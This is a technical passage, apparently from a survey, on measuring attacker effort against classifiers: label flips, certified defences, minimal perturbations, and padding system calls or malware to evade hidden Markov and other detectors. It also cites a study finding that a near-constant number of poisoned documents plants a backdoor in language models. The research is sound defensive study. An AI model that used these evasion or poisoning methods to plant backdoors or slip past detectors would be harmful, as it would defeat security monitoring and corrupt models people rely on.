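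### Two-class machines

A two-class machine learns from labelled examples, so an attacker can change labels as well as insert points. Bhargava summarises early work on support vector machines that covered both attacks. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov compared random label flips with flips chosen to do the most damage. In 2012 they showed that an attacker can calculate how a new training point will shift the boundary and use this to construct harmful points.

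The 2012 attack is designed to make the machine worse in general, so the number of points it inserts is a poor measure of the effort needed to get one target accepted. When Bhargava used it for the latter purpose against one-class machines with a Gaussian kernel, its success rate ranged from 10% to 100% across nine groups of targets, while Bhargava's own attack always succeeded. On one type of network attack, the 2012 method used 10.5 points on average and Bhargava's used 3.1.

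*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes the minimum number of label changes that would alter the answer of a classifier with a flat boundary for one particular input. It gives examples of handwritten digits for which one or two changed labels are enough.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) gives a fast, exact method for finding the fewest label flips that change the answer of one kind of support vector machine. When the penalty for training errors is low enough, every training point gets the same weight. The machine's score for an input is then a sum that adds or subtracts each training point's similarity to the input, depending on the point's label. Flipping a label reverses the sign of that point's contribution, so an attacker who wants to use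 the fewest flips should start with the largest contributions that support the current answer. If the sum is 10 and the largest of these contributions are 3, 2 and 1, the first flip reduces the sum to 4, the second to 0 and the third to −2, so the answer changes after three flips. The low penalty reduces accuracy somewhat on clean data, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that the machine remained competitive.

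### Guaranteed numbers of harmless insertions

For most classifiers, nobody can calculate the exact minimum number of inserted points, but a classifier can be designed so that a lower bound is easy to prove. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, assigning each point by its content alone. It trains one model on each part, and the models vote on each new input. An inserted point goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

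The margin of the vote then determines how many insertions the result is guaranteed to survive. Suppose 100 models vote, with 70 for the winning class and 20 for the runner-up. Each insertion can at worst move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 50 by two. The result therefore survives 25 insertions, or 24 if a tie would go to the runner-up. The proof covers every possible attack and makes no assumption about the distribution of the data.

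The guarantee is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single bad point is always enough to change a model's vote. Splitting the training data into more parts gives the attacker more votes to overturn, but leaves each model less data to learn from. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that models can learn from few examples, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they certified half against only nine insertions, equivalent to about 0.02% of the 50,000 training images.

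Later methods obtain stronger guarantees from the votes. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each training point in several models in a controlled way. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) holds a second vote between the two leading classes and reports improvements of about 12% to 27% over the best earlier results.

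The highest certified numbers from 2026 are for label flips. Mohgaonkar and colleagues do not assume that one bad label is enough to change a model's vote. They calculate how many flips each model withstands, then find the fewest flips that would overturn the overall vote. On CIFAR-10, the median certified number among correctly classified images was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Their exact method for a single support vector machine, trained on all of CIFAR-10, certified some images against as many as 1,000 flips, or 2% of the training labels. The older voting method certified none beyond 500, the most that a unanimous vote of 1,000 models can guarantee.

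The figures of nine and 219 are not directly comparable because they apply to different attackers. An attacker who can only flip labels cannot change the images, so the method can safely extract features from the images without their labels. That safeguard is lost when the attacker inserts points and chooses both image and label. The results also carry over exactly only to neural networks of infinite width, which behave like kernel machines. For real networks they are approximate, and the approximation improves with width.

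Other work extends guarantees to other situations. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) treats choosing each word fragment as a classification, so that models can vote on generated text. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers attackers who change both the training data and the later input. It adds random noise and calculates how much a limited change to either could affect the result.

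This kind of guarantee applies only to a particular trained classifier. The guarantee of nine insertions on CIFAR-10 applies to a vote among many networks, not to an ordinary network trained on the same images. Nine is also only a lower bound, so a tenth insertion may well be harmless.

### Count or percentage?

A percentage is probably a more useful unit than a count for the centroid detector and the one-class support vector machine. The number of insertions for both grows in proportion to *n* in the formulas above, so a percentage measured on a small training set should hold roughly for a large one.

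For DBSCAN and local outlier factor, by contrast, the formulas start from a fixed number of points, such as 30 within a radius or 20 neighbours. The size of the training set matters only through the normal points that already lie near the target, so more data can make the attack easier. The 6% that Bhargava measured for DBSCAN is about 42 points out of 700. With 70,000 training points and the same settings, 42 points (0.06%) or fewer would probably still be enough. An operator with that much data might well choose different settings, but the effort would then depend on those settings rather than on the amount of data.

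With voting, the maximum guarantee is half the number of models. If the operator collects more data without adding parts, the guaranteed percentage falls, but the guaranteed count can grow with the data if the operator adds more parts of the same size.

Percentages also need a stated base. In the growing-set example, the attacker's 545 points are 54.5% of the original training set but 35.3% of the final one. Kloft and Laskov's percentages are shares of the traffic that arrives during the attack. In the fixed-size example, an attacker with 31% of that traffic eventually succeeds, but only after inserting about 1.5 times as many points as the training set holds.

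For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to be a better unit than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number needed to plant a backdoor hardly changed between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments) over that range, so the share the attacker had to supply fell roughly fortyfold.

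## How far must an input be moved to cross the boundary?

An attacker who can't access the training data has to change the input instead. The effort is then the minimal perturbation, which is the size of the smallest change that moves the input across the decision boundary. Each family of classifiers needs its own method for computing or bounding it.

### Defining the distance

The minimal perturbation of an input *x* with correct label *y* is, as before, the smallest change δ for which *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y*. The full definition also requires *x* + δ ∈ *X*, where *X* is the set of possible inputs, such as images whose pixel values all lie between 0 and 1. The size ‖δ‖ usually means one of four distances:

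- ℓ0 is the number of features changed.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs.
- ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one feature.

If an attacker changes one feature by 3 and another by 4, the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are 2, 7, 5 and 4. Each distance favours a different kind of attack. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) note that minimising ℓ0 leads to large changes in a few features, and minimising ℓ∞ to small changes in many. When every feature is either 0 or 1, ℓ∞ is useless because every change has size 1.

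The minimal perturbation also determines robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker may change each one within a budget ε. An input counts toward this share if its minimal perturbation is larger than ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates each input's minimal perturbation once and uses the results to plot robust accuracy at every budget.

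### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, and the distance to it is

|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖\*,

where ‖*w*‖\* is the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is the most that a change of size 1 can alter the score, so dividing the score by it gives the size of change needed to bring the score to zero. For ℓ2 the dual norm is the ℓ2 length of *w*. For ℓ∞ it is the sum of the weights, ignoring signs, and for ℓ1 it is the largest single weight.

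Suppose *w* = (3, 4), *b* = −5 and *x* = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Distance | Calculation | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 20 / 5 = 4 | Lower the features by 2.4 and 3.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 20 / 7 ≈ 2.86 | Lower both features by 2.86 |
| ℓ1 | 20 / 4 = 5 | Lower the second feature by 5 |

These changes end exactly on the boundary, and even a tiny further step crosses it. The ℓ0 distance is 1, because changing the second feature alone is enough.

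The limits of *X* can increase these distances. If neither feature can be negative, the attacker can lower the second by only 4 and must also lower the first by 1.33. The ℓ1 distance then rises to 5.33 and the ℓ0 distance to 2, while the other two distances stay the same.

The number of features matters too. If an image has 784 pixels, each with a weight of 1, and its score is 20, the attacker needs to change each pixel by only about 0.026.

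With more than two classes, the calculation finds the distance to the boundary between the predicted class and each of the others, then takes the smallest. This is simple arithmetic, so the exact distance can be computed for linear classifiers of any practical size.

### Kernel machines and neural networks

A kernel machine computes the score

*f*(*x*) = Σ α*ᵢ* *K*(*x*, *xᵢ*),

where *K* measures the similarity between the input and training point *xᵢ*, and α*ᵢ* is a learned weight. With a non-linear kernel the boundary is curved, and there is no general formula for the distance to it. Neural networks have the same problem. The search for the nearest error is also non-convex, which means that an attacker can reach a point where no small step helps although a better solution exists elsewhere.

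Attackers usually search by gradient descent. The gradient gives the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest. The attacker moves the input a small step that way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step exceeds the limit on how far the input may move, the attacker brings the input back within it. Biggio and colleagues used this method to attack support vector machines, some with flat boundaries and others with curved ones.

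*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) takes larger steps by reusing the linear formula. At each step, it replaces the classifier with a linear one that has the same score and slope at the current point, then moves the input to the linear classifier's boundary.

For example, suppose a classifier has one feature, *x*, and the score *x*² − 4, and the input is 5. The boundary is at 2, so the true distance is 3. At 5 the score is 21 and the slope is 10, so the first jump is 2.1 and ends at 2.9. The next two jumps end at about 2.14 and 2.005. The jumps approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02, which takes the input to about 1.94.

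With many features, the jumps may reach a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change, but they believe it comes close. It found much smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and changes every pixel by the same amount. Against the image classifier GoogLeNet, the average change was 0.19% of the image's ℓ2 length with DeepFool and 4.7% with the single-step method. Against another network, CaffeNet, the figures were 0.27% and 3.5%. GoogLeNet therefore looked harder to fool than CaffeNet when measured with the single-step method, but easier when measured with DeepFool.

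Many attacks look for any error within a fixed budget rather than the smallest change that causes one. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) use bisection to turn one of these, AutoAttack (a standard set of four attacks), into a distance measurement. The procedure starts with a budget at which the attack fails and a larger one at which it succeeds, then tries the midpoint, keeps the half of the range where the result changes, and repeats. Seven runs narrow a starting range of 0 to 0.1 to less than 0.001. Only the upper end of the final range is a valid bound on the minimal perturbation, because a failed attack doesn't prove that no error exists within its budget.

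Different attacks also do best on different inputs. Scionis and colleagues run several attacks and keep the smallest successful change for each input. Their ℓ2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks trained to resist attacks. It was limited to 4,000 passes through the network, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566.

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact distances for several kinds of classifier, but for a Gaussian-kernel support vector machine and a small neural network they could only estimate the distance, using the best attack they could find. In November 2026, Yadav and colleagues were still estimating the distance for both kinds of classifier.

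### Tree ensembles

Gradients don't help in attacking decision trees, because a tiny change to a feature usually doesn't change the result of any comparison, so the slope of the score is zero.

The attacker also can't treat the trees separately, as a small example shows:

- Tree A gives −3 if *x*₁ < 3 and +2 otherwise.
- Tree B gives +4 if *x*₁ < 5 and −1 otherwise.
- Tree C gives +1 if *x*₂ < 4 and −2 otherwise.

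The input (6, 1) scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and the attacker wants a negative total. The lowest leaves are −3, −1 and −2, but no input reaches all three, because *x*₁ would have to be both below 3 and at least 5. Changing *x*₁ alone never makes the total negative. The smallest successful change raises *x*₂ from 1 to 4, which brings the total to −1.

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote this search as a mixed-integer linear program, a kind of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and all the constraints are linear. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each distinct comparison, such as "*x*₁ < 3", and another variable for each leaf. Its constraints are as follows.

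1. The comparisons must be consistent. If *x*₁ is below 3, it is also below 5.
2. Each tree has exactly one active leaf, which must agree with the comparisons on the path to it.
3. The sum of the active leaves must have the opposite sign from the original score.

The program minimises the distance, which it can calculate from the comparison variables because, in the best attack, each feature either keeps its value or moves just past a threshold, so only a finite number of values matter. A general-purpose solver splits the possibilities into cases and discards any case that can't beat the best attack found so far. When no cases remain, that attack's distance is the exact minimum.

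Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by turning logic puzzles into ensembles. Each condition in a puzzle becomes a tree, and the trees' outputs add up to a positive total only when an input satisfies every condition. A method that solved the problem quickly for every ensemble would therefore also solve all these puzzles quickly.

Exact distances are often easier to find for ordinary ensembles. Kantchelian and colleagues found them for 100 images of handwritten digits against 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4, trained one after another to correct earlier errors. But the solver they used did not finish in a day on an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth 6 that they had trained to resist attacks.

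Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) made the search faster in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*. They noticed that successful attacks on an ensemble tend to change the same few features, so they search only those features first, removing the branches that the input can no longer reach. They run the full search only if this fails. Their methods were 7.7 times faster on average and up to 35 times faster at best. Proving that no attack exists still requires the full search, because an attack might change other features.

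In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) used the solver only to check whether an error existed within a set distance of the input, which may be much easier than finding the smallest distance that causes an error. The checks took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. The time increased steeply with the depth and number of trees, and random forests generally took about ten times as long as standard boosted trees.

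In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) ran the same kind of exact search on two detectors of network attacks, a random forest of 100 trees and a boosted ensemble of 300. At the larger of two budgets, the search proved that the random forest would still detect between 98.8% and 99.3% of the attacks, and the boosted trees between 99.3% and 99.7%. The solver left only 49 cases undecided across all runs. Exact search therefore usually works for ensembles of a few hundred trees on tabular data, although the solver may still fail on a particular ensemble or input.

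Zaro's attacker could change only 42 of the 82 features, because it does not control things such as the victim's replies. Zaro suggests that the trees resisted the attack well because many of their comparisons use features the attacker could not change, but does not test this.

### Nearest neighbours

In the nearest-neighbour rule with K = 1, each training point has a cell containing all the inputs closer to it than to any other training point. The attacker must move the input into the nearest cell with a different label.

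Moving straight towards the nearest training point with another label seems the obvious strategy, but Wang and colleagues show that it can be far from optimal. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the nearest training point with the correct label is at (0, 3), and a point with another label is at (4, 0). Moving straight towards (4, 0) changes the answer after 0.875 units. The boundary between the two training points is a slanted line, and the shortest way to it is at a right angle. That distance is

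(4² − 3²) / (2 × 5) = 0.7,

where 5 is the distance between the training points.

With many training points, a cell has many flat sides, and the nearest place to enter it may be a corner where several sides meet. Listing all the sides and corners is impractical when there are many features. Wang and colleagues instead solve a quadratic program for each training point whose label differs from the input's. Each program finds the smallest change that brings the input at least as close to that point as to every training point with the input's label. The smallest of these changes is the exact answer. A quick lower bound can rule out most of the differently labelled points without solving their programs.

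Wang and colleagues used this method to compute exact results on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. When K is larger, the attacker has to change a majority vote, and the number of constraints grows exponentially with K, so the method gives only upper and lower bounds.

The smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary can be computed exactly and efficiently only for some combinations of the distance the classifier uses and the distance used to measure the perturbation. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) studies classifiers that compare an input with a few learned examples, called prototypes. If the classifier uses ℓ2 distance to find the nearest prototype, the smallest perturbation can be computed efficiently under ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. If it uses ℓ1, the computation is efficient only for ℓ∞ perturbations. If it uses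 ℓ∞, the computation is NP-hard for all three kinds of perturbation when each feature has a limited range.

Voráček and Hein also give a lower bound that works for any distance obeying the triangle inequality, provided the classifier and the attacker use the same distance. The bound is half the difference between the input's distance to the nearest wrong prototype and its distance to the nearest correct one. In the example above, the bound is (4 − 3) / 2 = 0.5, and the exact value is 0.7.

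### Centroid and one-class detectors

An anomaly detector has a closed normal region, so the distance an input must be moved depends on which side of the boundary it starts from. An attacker must move an attack into the region to hide it, or move a normal input out of the region to cause a false alarm.

A centroid detector classifies inputs as normal if they lie inside a ball whose radius is the threshold *r*. For an attack at distance *d* from the centre, the minimal ℓ2 perturbation is *d* − *r*, directly towards the centre. For a normal input at distance *d*, it is *r* − *d*, directly away from the centre. A k-means detector has several balls, and the attacker moves the input into the nearest one. These distances are exact at any size.

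The analysis assumes that the attacker can change every feature. If the features the attacker can't change already put the input further than *r* from the centre, changing the others won't get it accepted.

The distance to the boundary is harder to find for a one-class support vector machine. With a Gaussian kernel, the region it accepts may be irregular or split into separate parts, so the search for the nearest accepted point is non-convex, as with other kernel machines. Gradient-based search can also fail far from the training data, where every similarity is almost zero and the score is nearly flat.

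The geometry still bounds the minimal perturbation. Suppose the similarity between two points at distance *t* is exp(−*t*²/2), the weights on the support vectors add up to 1, and the detector accepts scores of at least 0.1. The score is a weighted average of similarities, so an accepted point must have a similarity of at least 0.1 to some support vector, which puts it within √(2 ln 10) ≈ 2.15 of that vector. If the training point nearest to an attack is 100 units away and the detector accepts that training point, the minimal perturbation is between 97.85 and 100. Moving the attack to the training point gives the upper bound, and bisection along the line between them can lower it.

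### Lower bounds for neural networks

Most neural networks are too large for an exact answer. Many of them use units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. A verifier can use a yes-or-no variable to represent which of these each unit does, then solve a mixed-integer program, as with trees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Even at that size, exact methods worked only when the training method had limited what the network could learn. In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues still wrote that exact verification was generally possible for trees but not for state-of-the-art networks.

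Verifiers for larger networks guarantee a radius smaller than the true distance to the boundary because they allow for values the network cannot produce. One approach calculates a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. Suppose two units both copy a pixel whose value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third unit subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two ranges separately gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can build up over many layers, and the method may then fail to certify a safe input.

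A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the score can change. If the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, an input with a score of *m* is at least |*m*|/*L* from the boundary. For a linear classifier, *L* is the dual norm of the weights, and the bound is exact. For a network, multiplying the layers' limits gives a valid *L*, but usually one that is much too high. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the product is 1,024, even though there may be no change that all ten would double.

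The Lipschitz bound can also be very weak for kernel machines. In the one-class example, the score changes by at most 0.607 per unit of distance. An attack 100 units away scores almost zero, about 0.1 below the threshold, so the Lipschitz bound is 0.1 / 0.607 ≈ 0.16, while the geometric bound is 97.85.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing requires no knowledge of how a classifier works. It builds a new classifier *g* from a base classifier *f* by adding random noise to the input many times and taking *f*'s most frequent output. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve), with standard deviation σ for each feature.

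Let *p_A* be the probability that *f* gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p_B* the probability of the next most common. Cohen and colleagues proved that *g* gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

*R* = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) − Φ⁻¹(*p_B*)].

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point that has a share *p* of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. If σ = 0.5, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(*p_A*) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(*p_B*) = −1.28, so *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

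The proof uses the worst base classifier that fits these probabilities. With two classes, this is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's change. As the attacker moves the input towards that boundary, more of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side. In the example, their share reaches one half after 0.64 units. No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about *f*.

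If *f* itself is linear, *g* gives the same answers as *f*, and *R* is the exact distance to the boundary. In the earlier example with a score of 20, the ℓ2 distance was 4. With σ = 2, about 97.7% of noisy copies stay on the correct side, and the formula gives *R* = 2 × 2 = 4.

For a neural network, nobody can calculate *p_A* exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input. Each certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The largest radius they can certify with that many copies is about 4σ, because *p_A* might be slightly below 1 even if every copy gets the same answer.

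Certification took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed network classified 67% of the test images correctly and had a certified radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it certified 12% at a radius of 3 but classified only 44% correctly. An ℓ2 change of size 1 is enough to turn one colour value in one pixel from its minimum to its maximum.

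The same procedure works for a random forest, a nearest-neighbour rule or any other classifier with numerical features, if it usually classifies noisy inputs correctly. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier *g*, which can differ from the original *f* outside the linear case. A certified radius for a smoothed forest is therefore not a lower bound on the effort needed to make the original forest err.

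## How is effort measured for sequence models such as hidden Markov models?

The distances used so far compare two inputs feature by feature. A hidden Markov model takes as input a sequence of symbols, such as the bytes of a packet, the instructions in a program file, or the system calls a program makes to have the operating system open a file or send data. Software usually stores these symbols as numbers, which serve only as labels. If 5 stands for "read" and 6 for "write", then 5.5 has no meaning, and 6 is no more similar to 5 than 200 is.

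Comparing sequences position by position doesn't work well either. If an attacker puts an x in front of *abcdef* and drops the f, the result, *xabcde*, differs from the original at all six positions, although the attacker made only two edits. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) gives both of these reasons for measuring changes to sequences in edits.

### Counting edits

Edit distance is the smallest number of permitted operations that turn one sequence into another. If the attacker may insert, delete and substitute single symbols, this is the Levenshtein distance. A narrower set of operations defines a different distance. *AdaptDel* (2025) points out that if an attacker can delete but not insert, the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A.

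The measured effort also depends on what counts as a symbol. Replacing one five-byte instruction can count as five edits to a byte sequence or as one edit to an instruction sequence.

An edit count doesn't show whether the attack still works. An intruder who needs certain system calls in a certain order can't delete them, but can often add harmless calls around them. Studies of such attacks therefore tend to report the length of the final sequence or the padding ratio (harmless material divided by original material). *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* (2018) uses the percentage of attack actions that the attacker alters.

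### How a hidden Markov model scores a sequence

The forward algorithm computes the probability of a sequence without listing every possible history of hidden states. For each state, it keeps the probability of having produced all the symbols so far and being in that state now. At each new symbol, it updates these numbers with

α*ₜ*(*j*) = [Σ*ᵢ* α*ₜ*₋₁(*i*) × *aᵢⱼ*] × *bⱼ*(*oₜ*),

where *aᵢⱼ* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *bⱼ*(*oₜ*) is the probability that state *j* emits the new symbol.

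In Jurafsky and Martin's ice cream diary, the first day is hot with probability 0.8. Each later day is hot with probability 0.6 if the day before was hot and 0.5 if it was cold. The diarist eats 3 ice creams with probability 0.4 on a hot day and 0.1 on a cold day, and 1 ice cream with probability 0.2 on a hot day and 0.5 on a cold day.

| Day | Eaten | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
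| 2 | 1 | (0.32 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.0404 | (0.32 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.069 |
| 3 | 3 | (0.0404 × 0.6 + 0.069 × 0.5) × 0.4 ≈ 0.0235 | (0.0404 × 0.4 + 0.069 × 0.5) × 0.1 ≈ 0.0051 |

The last row adds up to 0.0286, which rounds to the 0.029 given earlier. With 10 states and 100 symbols, the algorithm needs roughly 10,000 multiplications, while there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories.

Suppose the diary says 4 on the second day and the training data contained no 4. Neither state can emit a 4, so both numbers in the second row become zero. Every later number is a sum of multiples of these two, so the whole sequence scores zero, however ordinary the rest of it is. The same effect stopped some of the poisoning attacks on colours. Designers often avoid it by giving unseen symbols a small probability. The effort needed to hide such a symbol then depends on the probability they choose.

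Probabilities also shrink as sequences grow, because each symbol multiplies the total by a number usually below 1. Detectors therefore often take the logarithm and divide by the length to get an average score per symbol. An attacker can raise this average by padding the sequence with likely symbols, whereas under a threshold on the total score, extra symbols could not make an attack look more normal.

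### A padding example

Suppose an attack has *m* symbols with an average log-probability of −6. Harmless symbols average −2, and the detector flags any sequence that averages below −3. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a symbol's score doesn't depend on its neighbours. With *k* harmless symbols added, the average is

(−6*m* − 2*k*) / (*m* + *k*).

This reaches the threshold of −3 when *k* = 3*m*. Each attack symbol falls 3 short of the threshold and each harmless symbol exceeds it by 1, so the attacker needs three harmless symbols for every attack symbol, or 24 for an attack of 8 symbols.

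This number depends heavily on the threshold. At −4 the same attack needs only 8 harmless symbols, at −2.5 it needs 56, and at −2 no number is enough. A single rare symbol can also raise the number. If one of the eight symbols scored −20 instead of −6, the attacker would need 14 more harmless symbols.

The measured effort also depends on which edits are permitted. Replacing an attack symbol with a harmless one raises the total by 4, so 6 substitutions would raise it as much as 24 insertions. But replacing 6 of the 8 symbols would probably stop the attack from working.

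In a real hidden Markov model, neighbouring symbols affect each other's scores. Suppose every join between attack and harmless symbols lowers the total by 5. Padding in one block at the end creates one join and raises the requirement from 24 to 29, while padding after every attack symbol creates 15 joins and raises it to 99. The requirement can also fall if the attacker finds harmless symbols that make the attack symbols less surprising.

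Many detectors judge each position of a sliding window separately, so padding at the end doesn't change the score of a window in the middle. With windows of eight symbols and the same simple scores, an attacker who wants to evade detection has to spread the padding out so that no window contains more than two attack symbols.

### Mimicry of system calls

A mimicry attack hides an intrusion by making it resemble a program's normal behaviour. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested the idea on pH, a detector that learns which short runs of system calls a program normally makes. They set the run length to six calls and trained pH on two days of file downloads from an FTP server.

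They started from a published attack with 15 system calls. A search found no way to hide it by adding harmless calls, because three of its call types always caused a mismatch. They then changed the attack to use eight calls, with a similarly harmful result. This time the search found a sequence of 135 calls with no mismatches, which is about 16 harmless calls for each attack call.

The figure of 135 is an upper bound because the search stopped at the first sequence it found and did not look for the shortest. Wagner and Soto checked the sequence with a related detector, stide, but did not turn it into a working attack. They expected their approach to extend to hidden Markov models but did not test them. They also say they did not study how much effort or knowledge an attacker would need.

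They also assumed that the intruder could take control of the program without leaving a trace in its system calls. Kayacık, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, in *Evolutionary Computation as an Artificial Attacker*, dropped that assumption. They attacked four Linux programs with known flaws and measured the break-in, during which the attacker gains control, as well as the exploit, the part that then does the harm. Their five detectors were:

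- **Stide**, which stores runs of six calls and flags any run it has not stored.
- **pH**, here with a window of nine calls, which records pairs of calls and their positions and slows a program down when anomalies cluster.
- **pHsm**, a variant of pH that looks at nine randomly chosen positions in a window of 20.
- **A first-order Markov model**, which flags any move from one call to the next that did not occur in training.
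- **A neural network**, which ignores order and checks how often each call occurs.

The white-box attacker searched each detector's stored patterns or training data for a sequence that looked normal. The black-box attacker saw only the detector's anomaly rate and any delay, and evolved a population of 500 candidate sequences, each at most 1,000 calls long, over about two days. The table gives the lowest and highest anomaly rates across the four programs for each attack against the detector it was made for.

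| Detector | Exploit only, white-box | Exploit only, black-box | With break-in, white-box | With break-in, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stide | 0% | 0.4–57.1% | 2.6–73.5% | 3.0–46.3% |
| pH | 0% | 0.1–11.7% | 9.9–78.3% | 8.1–48.6% |
| pHsm | 0% | 11.0–86.2% | 9.1–88.0% | 15.8–85.1% |
| Markov model | 0% | 0.1% | 1.3–33.0% | 0.2–21.1% |
| Neural network | 0.2–2.4% | 2.5–16.7% | 0.3–3.8% | 1.3–5.8% |

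Wagner and Soto's result holds up for the exploit alone, because the white-box search evaded all four order-based detectors without causing any anomalies. When the break-in was included, every attack caused anomalies.

Kayacık and colleagues conclude that the black-box attacks are as effective as the white-box ones. For stide, pH and the Markov model, this is roughly true when the whole attack is measured, but much of the effect comes from the length of the exploit. The break-in for one program, restore, takes 1,425 calls, and stide flags about 78% of them. Adding a perfectly normal exploit of 92 calls would lower the overall rate to about 73%, while adding a nearly normal one of 1,000 calls would lower it to about 46%. Both figures are close to the measured rates, so the longer exploit does better simply because it dilutes the break-in. On pHsm, however, the white-box attacks had lower overall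 rates for three of the four programs.

Diluting an attack does little against a detector that reacts to clusters of anomalies. pH delays a program by 0.01 × 2*ᶜ* seconds, where *c* is the number of anomalies among the last 128 calls. Ten anomalies cause a delay of about 10 seconds, and thirty cause a delay of about four months. The white-box attack on samba, a file-sharing program, had an anomaly rate of only 9.9%, but pH would have delayed it for far longer than the age of the universe. The attack on traceroute, a network tool, had a higher anomaly rate, 22.9%, but it could have finished because its delay was less than a second. Its break-in was only 53 calls long, compared with 3,868 for samba.

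*Can a good offense be a good defense?* (2010), a companion paper by the same researchers, gives one reason an attacker can't always add more padding. The flaw that lets the attacker in may leave room for only a limited number of calls. Changing the break-in is harder still, because the attacker may have to exploit the flaw in another way or use a different flaw.

The recorded exploit lengths don't give the minimum effort either. For traceroute, the white-box search produced exploits of 97 calls against the Markov model, 77 against stide and 38 against pH. The 38-call exploit also got past the other two detectors with no anomalies, so the minimum for all three is at most 38 calls. Most of the black-box exploits were close to the 1,000-call limit, so their lengths reflect the limit more than the detectors.

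Unlike the hidden Markov detectors described above, this Markov model counts transitions that never occurred in training and ignores how probable the others are. An attack made entirely of transitions that were rare in training would score 0% here but might still fall below a threshold on average log-probability.

### Padding malware

Mark Stamp's group at San José State University studied hidden Markov models as detectors of metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code each time it spreads. Their usual detector learns the instruction sequences of one malware family and flags files that score highly. The attacker therefore needs a low score, which reverses the padding example. If malware instructions score −2 on average, harmless ones score −6 and the threshold is −3, the attacker needs just over *m*/3 harmless instructions instead of 3*m*. A padding ratio for this kind of detector can't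 be compared with one for a detector trained on normal behaviour.

In *Metamorphic Worm That Carries Its Own Morphing Engine*, a master's project supervised by Stamp, Sridhara (2012) tested a worm with padding ratios between 0.5 and 4. The worm evaded both a hidden Markov detector, which used log-probability per instruction as its score, and conventional scanning for known code. *Chi-squared distance and metamorphic virus detection* reports that earlier attacks had evaded hidden Markov detectors by mixing in content from harmless files.

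These ratios are upper bounds for particular pieces of malware, and they depend on the detector including the padding when it scores a file. If the detector first removed code that has no effect, adding that code would not help the attacker.

### Proving a lower bound in edits

*RS-Del* adapts randomised smoothing to sequences. It makes many copies of the input, deletes most symbols from each at random, runs a base classifier on each shortened copy, and takes a vote of the predictions. An inserted or substituted symbol can affect a prediction only if it isn't deleted. If each symbol is deleted with probability *p*, the chance that all *r* of the attacker's symbols are deleted from a copy is *pʳ*, so the winning class's share of the vote can fall by at most 1 − *pʳ*.

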